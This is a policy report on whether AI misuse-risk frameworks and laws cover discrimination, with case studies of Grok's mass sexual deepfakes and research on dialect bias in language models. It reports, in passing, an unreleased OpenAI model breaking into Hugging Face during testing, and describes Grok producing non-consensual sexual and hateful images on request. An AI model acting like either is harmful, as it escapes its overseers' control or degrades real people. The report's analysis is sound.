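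The Digital Omnibus on AI, the Commission's proposed amendments to the Act, would affect models built into the largest platforms and search engines. Hacker and colleagues report that it would leave advance investigations of these combined services to the team that enforces the Digital Services Act. This could help with discrimination, since that law names it and has no requirement about frontier capabilities. It would not help with models that employers use outside these platforms. Hacker and colleagues also warn that this arrangement can work only if the team examines how a platform amplifies a model's faults, as with Grok's sexual deepfakes on X.

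The AI Office can influence which risks signatories list without a new law or a new version of the Code, because signatories must take account of relevant information it publishes or sends them when they compile their lists. If the AI Office ran matched tests on successive models and found that discrimination was getting worse, or that better models were leading employers to automate more rejections, a signatory would find it much harder to explain why the risk was not specific.

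## Harm thresholds in company safety frameworks and US state laws

The experts who wrote the EU Code removed discrimination from their compulsory list partly because they doubted that it was specific to the most advanced models. American companies and state legislators rely more on harm thresholds, such as a number of deaths or a dollar amount of damage. Discrimination could in principle pass such a threshold if it affected enough people, but the thresholds usually come with other conditions, such as how suddenly the harm arrives or what the model does to cause it.

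### OpenAI's five criteria

The most explicit test is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI gives a capability its closest attention, as a "Tracked Category", if the resulting risk meets five criteria, which it based partly on Meta's framework:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests of the capability closely track the potential for that harm.
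3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools of about 2021, at that scale, by that actor or for that cost.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the severe harm immediately, or no feasible measure could prevent or repair it.

In April 2025, three categories qualified under OpenAI's framework: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. If a model reaches the "High" threshold in one of them, OpenAI commits not to release it until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. An internal committee judges whether the safeguards are good enough, and the company's leaders make the final decision.

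Here is how the criteria apply to a biological weapon and to two kinds of discrimination in hiring:

| Criterion | Model helps a novice make a biological weapon | Employer tells a model to reject one group | Model ranks one group lower unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes for serious harm, doubtful for harm on this scale | The same |
| Measurable | Yes, through proxies such as laboratory troubleshooting | Yes, by giving the model discriminatory instructions | Yes, with matched applications |
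| Severe | Yes | Only if a very large number of employers did it | Only if one model screened a very large share of applicants |
| Net new | Yes, if the novice could not have succeeded in 2021 | Partly | Mostly not |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |

Deliberate discrimination has some claim to be "net new". Simple software could already filter out applicants by surname in 2021, but a model can also supply a plausible excuse for each refusal, as in the letting example. Unintended bias has a weaker claim because it was already a problem in the 2010s, when Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting tool after finding that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's".

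The last criterion is ambiguous, but OpenAI is asking about the severe harm as a whole. Discrimination would reach that scale only after millions of decisions, and in the meantime somebody could notice the problem and correct the model. On a literal reading, every rejection would qualify, because a rejected applicant loses the job immediately.

OpenAI does not apply the criteria very strictly to the risks it does track. It tracks cyberattacks partly because a model could increase the volume of attacks that criminals already carry out. That harm also builds up over time, and victims can repair some of it. Nuclear weapons are only a "Research Category", which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds, and it says it cannot fully study their development outside a classified setting. A very severe risk can therefore be left out of the top category because it is hard to test. Hiring bias is much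 easier to test, and is left out mainly because the harm is too small.

### What OpenAI changed in 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The new framework has a much lower threshold. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. The categories are cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

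Harmful manipulation is the most revealing addition. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework because it did not meet the criteria. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported the change. A year later OpenAI added harmful manipulation, a closely related risk, presumably because the EU Code requires signatories to assess it. OpenAI still had no settled way to measure this risk. It called its approach "exploratory" and suggested that monitoring after release might work better than testing beforehand.

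So a company can add a risk that fails its own criteria when regulators require it. If the EU experts had kept discrimination on their compulsory list, OpenAI would probably have added a category for that too, and the tests would have been easier to design.

The Preparedness Framework came under pressure in August. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that one of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face during testing, and that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised a broader framework combining monitoring, alignment (making models behave as intended) and security, but did not mention the five criteria or bias. In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for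 its new training practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

These events also show that a threshold can make a company spend time and money before it releases a model, but that even the highest rating may not prevent the release. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and required monitoring that used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. It then released Astra in September with stronger safeguards, although OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level.

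### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and does not define it with a number. The thresholds in the July 2026 version include significant help for people with basic technical training who want to make chemical or biological weapons. A higher threshold concerns new weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. Others cover sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research. Discrimination would come close to the policy's standard for catastrophic risk only if it destabilised a society.

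For the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind looked for the main ways a model could cause severe harm, and then for the minimum capabilities each would require. It applied this method to CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misaligned models. The method works for weapons because a model that knows too little chemistry can't help much in building one, but it works badly for bias because a model can treat applicants unfairly at any level of ability.

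The companies differ in how firmly a threshold binds them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, early versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In February 2026, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. It argued that if only the careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, under conditions that include publicly disclosing the change.

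Not every weapons threshold absolutely bars a model's release. The contrast between the treatment of weapons and bias is greater at OpenAI than at Anthropic, because OpenAI still says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

### Where the companies deal with bias instead

Anthropic and OpenAI both say harms outside their frontier frameworks matter and are dealt with elsewhere. Anthropic points to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. OpenAI says it studies "preventing bias in our products" outside the framework, and cites research on whether ChatGPT treats users fairly.

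Usage policies set rules for customers, such as OpenAI's October 2025 prohibition on automating high-stakes decisions in areas like employment and housing without human review. Such a rule helps against deliberate discrimination, because OpenAI can close the account of an employer who tells a model to reject one group. It does much less about unintended bias, because a reviewer who checks applications one at a time will probably not notice that the model scores one group slightly lower, and may simply approve its rankings.

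Developers also publish test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In one set of tests for the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, OpenAI gave Astra forbidden requests that combined text and images and counted how often it responded safely. Astra generally did better than the previous model but worse on hate. OpenAI described that difference as not statistically significant and released the model.

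That was a reasonable decision, because a difference that may be due to chance is a poor reason to withhold a model. The example concerns hateful content rather than hiring, but it shows how differently OpenAI presents the two kinds of result. For cyberattacks, it publicly described in advance what a Critical model could do and what would follow. For its everyday safety tests, it refers to "our safety bar" but does not say, next to the scores, what score would delay a release. OpenAI could still withhold a model that did very badly, but outsiders could not point to a published commitment to do so.

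*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) proposes a middle option between a fixed limit and no duty. Because nobody can foresee every setting in which people will use a general model, the paper recommends that developers and the organisations using their models gather information about fairness, so that others can act on it in context. An employer could then see that a model showed a gap between groups in hiring tests and choose another. This would mostly help careful employers, and would do little for people who apply to careless ones unless a regulator also read the results.

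### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

Company frameworks served as a foundation for the state laws on frontier AI, as GovAI points out, so it is not surprising that the laws have a similar scope. California's law, SB 53, is officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Under its definition, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes:

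- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people; or
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.

The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things: gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon; carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evades the control of its developer or user.

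OpenAI's one-sentence summary of the threshold leaves out serious injuries and this list of conduct, so it is a poor guide to what the law covers. Anthropic addresses the statutory definition in separate compliance documents, not in its main policy.

SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. The largest developers must publish a framework for catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law does not set a level of risk at which they must withhold a model. Adding discrimination to the law's definition of catastrophic risk would therefore make developers explain how they assess and reduce it, but would not by itself stop any release.

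New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, defined harm somewhat differently. It covered "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of damage to "rights in money or property". The harm had to come about through a CBRN weapon, or through a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it. It did not have to come from a single incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that brought it close to California's law, with a start date of January 2027.

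### A hiring bias that costs more than $1 billion

Suppose employers use one frontier model to screen 5 million job applications, each from a different person. Bias causes the model to wrongly reject 2% of the applicants, or 100,000 people. They lose an average of $12,000 each in pay before finding other work, or $1.2 billion in total. These figures are invented.

The total is above California's $1 billion threshold, but the law has several other elements:

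| Element | Does the example meet it? |
|---|---|
| Foreseeable and material risk | Yes, if tests with matched applications had revealed the bias |
| Material contribution by the model | Probably, if employers followed its rankings |
| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | No |
| More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | The sum is large enough, but pay from a job that somebody never had is probably not property |
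| A single incident | Doubtful, since many employers made millions of separate decisions |
| Conduct on the list | No |

The property and single-incident elements leave some room for argument. A lawyer might say that the release of the biased model was the incident and that the 5 million decisions were its consequences. But the example would fail the last element however much money the applicants had lost, because the model did not help with a weapon, carry out a cyberattack, commit one of the listed crimes or escape anyone's control.

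Now suppose that a model working without human oversight breaks into a payment system and takes $12,000 from each of the same 100,000 people. The total loss is still $1.2 billion, but it is now a loss of property, the theft is plausibly a single incident, and both cyberattacks and theft are on the list. California's definition would cover the theft but not the hiring bias, even though the same people lose the same amount.

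Even if the employers had told the model to discriminate, the example would fall outside California's law, because deliberate discrimination is not on its list either. The original New York definition would have removed two of the obstacles, because it did not require a single incident and "rights in money" might have covered a claim for lost pay. But the example would still have fallen outside that definition, since discrimination in hiring is usually a civil wrong and not a crime.

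OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework excludes the example because the harm is too small, whereas California excludes it because of the form of the harm. OpenAI's term "economic damage" is broad enough to include lost pay, but the example's $1.2 billion is far below the threshold of hundreds of billions. To reach even $200 billion at $12,000 per person, almost 17 million people would have to miss out on a job because of a model. With a bias of 2 percentage points, that would take more than 800 million applications.

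The $1.2 billion also depends on how human recruiters would have treated the same applicants. If they would have wrongly rejected 1.5 points of them, the model adds only half a point, which comes to 25,000 people and $300 million. And when an employer rejects one applicant, it often hires another, who gains much of the pay that the first one lost, so the damage to the economy could be much smaller than the damage to the victims. This is a weakness of measuring discrimination in dollars, because unfair treatment wrongs the rejected applicant even if someone equally deserving gets the job.

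### Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination

Colorado legislators took the opposite approach in a May 2024 law, defining algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that results from the use of an AI system and disfavours people because of a protected characteristic. The definition doesn't require intent or a minimum number of victims or amount of loss, so in the hiring example, just one of the 100,000 wrongful rejections could meet it.

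The law applied to AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. Developers and the organisations using the systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. Employers, for instance, would have to assess a system's impact, tell applicants it was being used, explain any rejection, and offer a chance to appeal. Only the state's attorney general could enforce these duties.

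These duties are much closer to ordinary civil-rights law than to a misuse-risk framework. They depend on the decision a system helps make, not on the computing power used to build the model, so they can apply to a simple scoring program as well as a frontier model. It was less clear how far they applied to a company that supplied only the general-purpose model in someone else's hiring tool.

The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but in August 2025 legislators postponed it to the end of June 2026. President Trump singled it out in his December 2025 order. In 2026 legislators proposed a narrower law that would rely more on notices and explanations than on a general duty to prevent discrimination. The 2024 text shows that legislators can define discriminatory harm without a catastrophe threshold, but because the law was delayed, it offers no evidence that the duties work.

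California's threshold may have survived better because it is narrow. It affects a few large developers, most of which already had frameworks for the same risks, whereas Colorado's duties would have applied to employers, landlords, banks and insurers across the state.

### Whether discrimination can wait until after release

Thresholds for severity and irreversibility have a good rationale. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, correcting the model afterward can't undo the deaths, so safeguards are useful only if they are already in place. Discrimination leaves more time to respond. Researchers can test a released model, applicants can complain, courts can award lost pay, and the developer can fix the bias before it affects more applicants. Delaying a useful model also deprives people of its benefits, which is easier to justify when the alternative might be thousands of deaths. OpenAI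 adds that a high threshold helps the gravest risks get proportionate attention.

This argument depends on people noticing discrimination and someone correcting it. But rejected applicants rarely know how a model scored other people, or even which model the employer used, and the employer may not know about the bias either.

Even proof of the bias would not identify its victims. Suppose employers turned down 4 million of the 5 million applicants in the example. The model wrongly rejected 100,000 of those 4 million, or one in 40, and nothing in an individual's file shows whether she is one of them. If a court ordered the employers to pay back the full $1.2 billion and divided it equally among everyone rejected, each person would get $300, while each real victim had lost $12,000.

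Litigation is also slow. In February 2023, after more than 100 rejections, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to process job applications. He alleged that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed other applicants over 40 to join his age claim, but the court had still not decided whether the software discriminated. If it did, some of those applicants would have been losing jobs for years.

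The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of reversal. A developer can retrain a biased hiring model to treat future applicants fairly, whereas retraining a model would not stop an epidemic that has already begun. That difference is a good reason not to treat hiring bias like a biological weapon. But the developer usually cannot undo what happened to past applicants, who are also badly placed to discover the bias themselves, so there is good reason to look for it before employers start using the model.

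A developer that finds a gap could also release the model but forbid its use in hiring until the gap falls below a published limit. OpenAI's safety committee can already recommend different conditions of deployment for the risks it tracks. Forbidding one use would burden the developer far less than delaying the release, but the rule's effect would depend on how well the developer could detect customers who ignored it.

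Correcting bias after release would not work for a model that people can download and run themselves, because the developer cannot monitor those copies or make their owners install a corrected version. A bias in such a model may last as long as anyone keeps using it, so the case for testing before release is stronger for these models.

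## Sexual deepfakes and targeted hate as deliberate misuse against groups

Misuse and discrimination overlap most when people deliberately use a model to hurt others and most of the victims belong to one group. The largest documented example began in late December 2025 on the social network X, where xAI's chatbot Grok has an account. Users found that they could reply to a woman's photograph and tell Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly.

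Demand for Grok's images surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared one it had made of him in a bikini, according to the New York Times analysis *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Over nine days, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, 14 times as many as in the previous nine.

### How many images, and of whom

Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. The Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse, worked separately, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the CCDH's counts. The third estimate, in Bouchaud's (2026) report *Grok Unleashed* for the research group AI Forensics, covers slightly earlier images.

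| | The Times | CCDH | Bouchaud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of the images | 1–7 January | 29 December–8 January | 25 December–1 January |
| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000, chosen at random | 20,000 |
| Method | Two AI models, with a selection checked by hand | AI-assisted classification | An AI model, with 100 images checked by hand |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexual positions, revealing clothing or suggestive fluids, for anyone | Anyone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini |
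| Share | At least 41% | 65% | 53% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3 million | None |

The estimates are closer than they seem. Women made up 81% of the people in minimal attire in Bouchaud's sample, so about 43% of all the images showed women dressed that way, close to the Times's 41%. The CCDH's figure is higher partly because it includes men and children. The CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because that estimate rests on so few images, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and classifier errors would widen it.

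None of these methods could show whether the person in the picture had consented. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini, for example, would have counted as sexualised under the CCDH's definition. But Bouchaud found that 97.5% of the people who called on Grok in a reply were replying to somebody else's post, which suggests that consent was rare, although the figure includes requests unrelated to images.

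Women were 74% of the people Grok depicted. Bouchaud's figures imply that about 60% of the pictures of women showed them in minimal attire, compared with about 40% of the other pictures of people. Users therefore chose women more often and undressed them more often. The women's median apparent age was 22.5. Only 6% of all the images showed public figures, so a safeguard that recognised only famous faces would have protected few of the victims.

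Most of the people asking for images seem to have been men. Bouchaud estimated this from profile pictures and first names, and both methods gave about 83%. However, fewer than a third of the users had a usable picture or name.

These figures show that some groups are victims more often than others, but not what motivates the users. Michael McNamara, one of the politicians who negotiated the EU's later ban on "nudification" apps, said in the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release that the apps serve to humiliate and degrade people, "overwhelmingly women". Some users presumably did want to degrade women, while others wanted sexual pictures or were joining in what they took for a joke. A threat profile does not have to settle this because, whatever the motive, the malicious task is to make a sexual image of a real person without their consent.

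### What X did

Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* pointed out that X's first public statement dealt with child sexual abuse material but not images of adults. On 8 January, X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users. The following week, it said nobody could use the account to put real people in revealing clothing. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X also promised to block such images elsewhere in Grok, but only where they are illegal.

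The restrictions had a quick effect on X itself. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from around half to below 10% by 13–14 January. Conger and colleagues noted that Grok still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Its separate website and app also still produced pictures more explicit than any Grok had posted on X, including full nudity.

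In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). By then SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, had told investors that its legal risks from Grok exceeded €460 million.

The speed of the improvement on X suggests that xAI could have added the safeguards before it released the feature. However, Grok's safety team reportedly had only two or three members for most of 2025, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

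### Which rules caught it

Regulators turned first to platform law. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a formal case on 26 January. The Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, including gender-based violence, and whether X sent it a special risk assessment first. X had published three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act, and Vergnolle found that none mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of CSAM a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it in the reports. As of early December 2026, the Commission had not decided the case.

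Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened its own case on 12 January, and it was still open in October, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). By then Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, including intimate image abuse and CSAM, and had not reached even provisional findings. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The UK's Online Safety Act only partly covers chatbots, however. According to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom concluded in February that xAI, which developed the model that made the images, was outside its jurisdiction in this investigation. The investigation therefore covered only X, the platform where the images spread.

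CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* reports that California, India, Malaysia and Britain's data protection regulator opened inquiries. Several countries blocked Grok altogether, according to an AFP story carried by LexisNexis.

Ofcom (2026) noted that creating and sharing such images may also be a criminal offence. But criminal law mostly deals with one offender at a time, and the 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample came from about 8,500 users. Prosecuting even a small share of the people behind millions of images would overwhelm the police.

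EU AI law had no specific ban when the images appeared. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final version of the Digital Omnibus on AI, added one. It forbids anyone to sell, provide or use an AI system that makes realistic images of an identifiable person's "intimate parts" or sexual activity without explicit consent, or that makes CSAM. The Commission had not proposed such a ban in November 2025. Member states and the Parliament each put one into their negotiating positions the following March, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

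A general-purpose chatbot can fall under the ban even if nobody designed it to make such images. The provider is liable if the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The safeguards must take account of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and correct reported misuse, as the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) explains. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

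The ban may still miss much of what happened on X. Its text, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), does not mention underwear or swimwear. It will be up to the Commission, in guidelines open for comment until January 2027, and eventually the courts to decide whether a picture of a woman in a bikini shows her "intimate parts".

Enforcement has also started slowly. Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU the day after the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban, The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported. The Commission has used platform law to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they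 are doing to keep these apps off their services, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*.

Open models are harder to control. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, reports that someone who removes the safeguards from such a model becomes responsible for the altered system. This protects the original developer but helps victims only if the authorities can find whoever made the changes.

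The same regulation postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, including hiring tools, from August 2026 to December 2027. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by a network of digital-rights groups, criticises the delay for leaving people without those safeguards for longer. The delay also weakens the case for the EU Code's narrow list of compulsory risks, because the drafters had said that other rules, including the postponed ones, would deal better with discrimination. Legislators evidently found it easier to agree on rules against deliberate abuse with a recognisable victim than on the duties of companies whose systems might be biased.

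### Whether misuse frameworks cover only catastrophes

No binding misuse-risk framework clearly required xAI to test for this abuse before releasing the feature. Here is where NCII stands in the main documents:

| Document | Place of NCII | Would it have required a test of Grok's image editing? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's two drafts | Covered in both; suggested as a threat to profile only in 2024 | No, because the guideline is voluntary |
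| EU Code of Practice | An example of a further risk, not a specified one | Only if the developer found the risk to be systemic |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Not a tracked risk | No, and it binds only OpenAI |
| California's SB 53 | Not covered | No |
| EU AI Act since 2 December 2026 | Prohibited | In effect yes, because a provider can hardly know that its safeguards are adequate without testing them |

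xAI had signed the Code's safety chapter. But it could have considered NCII and decided that the risk was not specific to the most advanced models, since much smaller image generators also make sexual deepfakes. The Digital Services Act came closer to requiring an assessment in advance, if the Commission is right to treat Grok as a major change to X.

California's SB 53 and most company thresholds cover only catastrophes, and even millions of sexual images would fall outside SB 53's thresholds. NIST's drafts and the EU Code's longer list of examples are not limited in this way. Drafters sometimes defend leaving discrimination out by saying that misuse frameworks are for catastrophes, but a drafter who includes non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) needs some other reason.

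One possible reason for covering non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is that it involves a recognisable malicious request, which a developer can teach a model to refuse. But so does an employer's instruction to reject applicants of one race, so this reason would also bring deliberate discrimination into scope. Another is that making or sharing NCII is a crime in many countries but, as with the British institute's remit, we can infer little about marginal risk from whether a wrong is a crime.

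The Grok case also shows how difficult it is to judge marginal risk from the model alone. Nudification tools had existed for years, and the best-known deepfake forum hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Because Grok was easy to use and posted its pictures directly into public conversations, it produced far more sexual images than that within days. Evaluators who tested only whether the model could digitally undress someone would have found little new, but they would have seen signs of the danger if they had considered NIST's questions about scale, frequency and cost.

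### Deliberate hate

Some users had Grok make hateful images as well as sexual ones. Bouchaud's sample included Nazi flags, SS insignia, pictures of Adolf Hitler, and ISIS flags and executions. Grok also complied with requests to put a teenage girl in an SS uniform and to turn her into a monster with Down syndrome. At least a quarter of the study's 50,000 posts mentioning Grok asked for images of some kind, but Bouchaud did not count the extremist images. His findings show that the safeguards let such images through, but they don't show how common the images were or how many people used them as propaganda.

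Some sexual deepfakes also expressed hate. Futurism reported that in early January, users made sexualised images of women in swastika bikinis, many of them giving Roman salutes, and that one of the targets was a Jewish Holocaust survivor. This looks like deliberate discriminatory misuse, since the picture degrades her as a woman and as a Jew. A handful of examples can't support an estimate of how often this happens.

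Most evidence on deliberate discrimination by employers and on hateful text comes from laboratory studies, as with *HireWatch* and the violent video game that CDT and Data & Society cited in 2024. These studies show how models respond to such requests, but they don't measure how many employers or extremists make them.

The companies that run chatbots could count these requests more easily than outsiders, because they see private conversations. Grok was unusual in posting its answers publicly, so researchers could study it within days. Outsiders might not learn of a similar surge of requests to a private chatbot unless the company published figures.

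Regulators have mostly dealt with hate after someone posts it. In May 2026, X promised Ofcom that it would review reports of illegal hate and terrorist content within set times and block British access to certain accounts run for banned organisations. Ofcom (2026) also required performance data every three months for a year. By October X had become faster, but Ofcom still had serious concerns, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). These promises apply to posts whether a person or a model made them. They may limit the spread of a hateful picture, but they do not stop a model from making it.

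### Whether safeguards must consider who is targeted

CDT and Data & Society argued that developers who ignore bias will choose poor remedies for misuse. The Grok case gives this some support, because X's first statement was about children when most of the people in the images were women. But X could see who was being hurt, since the images were on its own site and the victims were complaining there. A better explanation is that it was slow to restrict a popular feature.

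A block on sexual images of real people applies regardless of the person's sex, so knowing that most victims are women would not change it. The EU's ban likewise protects any "identifiable natural person", and AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) proposes requiring systems to ask for consent before depicting any real person.

A filter designed only to detect nudity can miss degrading images. Suppose a user asks a model to remove a Muslim woman's headscarf in a photograph of her. The result contains no nudity and would pass the filter, but the woman may find it as humiliating as another woman would find a fake nude. Removing a man's baseball cap is the same kind of edit and harms nobody. A developer has to know that people might target Muslim women in this way before it can write a rule against it, and would probably learn more by asking Muslim women than by testing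 the model.

CDT's claim is therefore right about harms whose meaning depends on the victim's identity and too strong for the rest.

### The free-expression objection

Consent is a fairly clear test for sexual deepfakes, but there is no equivalent test for hateful content. The First Amendment protects most hateful speech in the United States, whereas France and Germany restrict the display of Nazi symbols. If a framework required developers to prevent "hateful content", a company offering one model in all three countries might apply the strictest rule everywhere and refuse to help Americans with lawful speech.

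An image request also seldom makes its purpose clear. A history teacher and a neo-Nazi might both ask for a picture of a 1930s rally with swastika flags. Political satire raises the same problem. About a third of the public figures in Bouchaud's sample were politicians, and he took this as a sign that nothing prevented propaganda or disinformation. Some of the pictures may have been propaganda or disinformation, but people have always mocked politicians, and a filter that blocked every unflattering image of a president would protect the president more than the public.

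Critics of a wider scope also worry about who would decide which opinions to forbid. Governments can pressure companies through guidance as well as laws, and those decisions could change after each election. The British government told its AI Security Institute not to work on bias or freedom of speech, and the US administration has pressed European regulators to enforce the Digital Services Act less strictly.

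Supporters can reply that a refusal isn't a punishment, because anyone may still write the pamphlet without a model. This is a fair point about one company's voluntary rules, but it is weaker if the law requires the refusal or if most people come to write with a few companies' models. Companies can also vary their rules by country, as X said it would do for revealing images, so the strictest law doesn't have to apply everywhere.

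Abuse can silence people too. Grok posted sexual deepfakes of women in reply to their own posts, and someone who has seen that happen may stop posting. A rule against this may leave more people free to speak, though nobody has measured how many women left X or posted less because of the images.

The most useful reply is to define the misuse by what the user does to other people, not the opinion expressed. A threat profile could cover someone who uses a model to send thousands of racist threats to a local councillor, incite an attack on a mosque, or screen out tenants of one ethnic group. These acts are already unlawful in most democracies, including the United States, and the profile would apply whatever the user's politics. The profile would leave out a hateful essay addressed to nobody, though a developer's usage policy could still prohibit it.

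## Experiments on model bias, scale and safeguards

Parts of the dispute over scope depend on facts that researchers can test. Under the EU's rules, discrimination counts only if it is specific to the most advanced models, so it matters whether bias grows as models become more capable. A limit on bias that could delay a model's release requires a reliable way to measure bias. The complaint that narrow frameworks lead to poor remedies is stronger if safeguards already fail some groups more than others.

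### The dialect experiments

The best-known evidence that bias grows with model size is *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), which CDT used in Brussels. The main test used 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, and translations of the same tweets into standard American English. For example, "I be so happy" became "I am so happy". The researchers put each tweet into a sentence about the kind of person who would say it, and recorded the probability the model assigned to possible next words, such as "intelligent" or "lazy". The prompts never mentioned race. People who speak differently also tend to write about different things, so a second test used unrelated tweets in each dialect. The results were similar.

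The 12 models ranged from GPT-2 to a 2023 version of GPT-4. When the prompts named African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated them most strongly with positive adjectives such as "brilliant", but the strongest associations were all negative when the dialect was the only clue.

The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. They associated the dialect most strongly with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and standard English with jobs such as professor, psychologist and economist. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When sentencing defendants for first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of those who used the dialect and 22.8% of those who used standard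 English.

These figures show that dialect alone can change a model's judgement, though they don't predict real sentencing, since no court would decide a case on one tweet. Hofmann and colleagues also tested texts with random errors and texts in other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and found that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

Larger models predicted text in African American English more accurately and showed less prejudice when the prompts named African Americans, but they showed more when the dialect was the only clue. Training on human feedback, which developers use to make models helpful and inoffensive, did not remove this prejudice either. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the adjectives the models associated with African Americans averaged 0.22 in GPT-3, which had no such training, and 1.05 in GPT-3.5, which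 did. The adjectives for speakers of the dialect stayed at about −1.1.

The evidence on model size is weaker than the evidence on dialect because the largest of the four size classes contained only one model, and the classes mixed model families that differ in design and training data.

### Newer tests of hidden bias

*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of model size more cleanly by comparing a larger and a smaller version of each of four open model families. The researchers gave the models Wikipedia passages in seven German dialects and in standard German. They then asked for decisions about a dialect writer and a standard German writer, such as which one should apply for work as a psychiatrist and which as a farmworker. The larger version made significantly more stereotypical decisions in 22 of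 24 comparisons, and the other two showed no significant difference.

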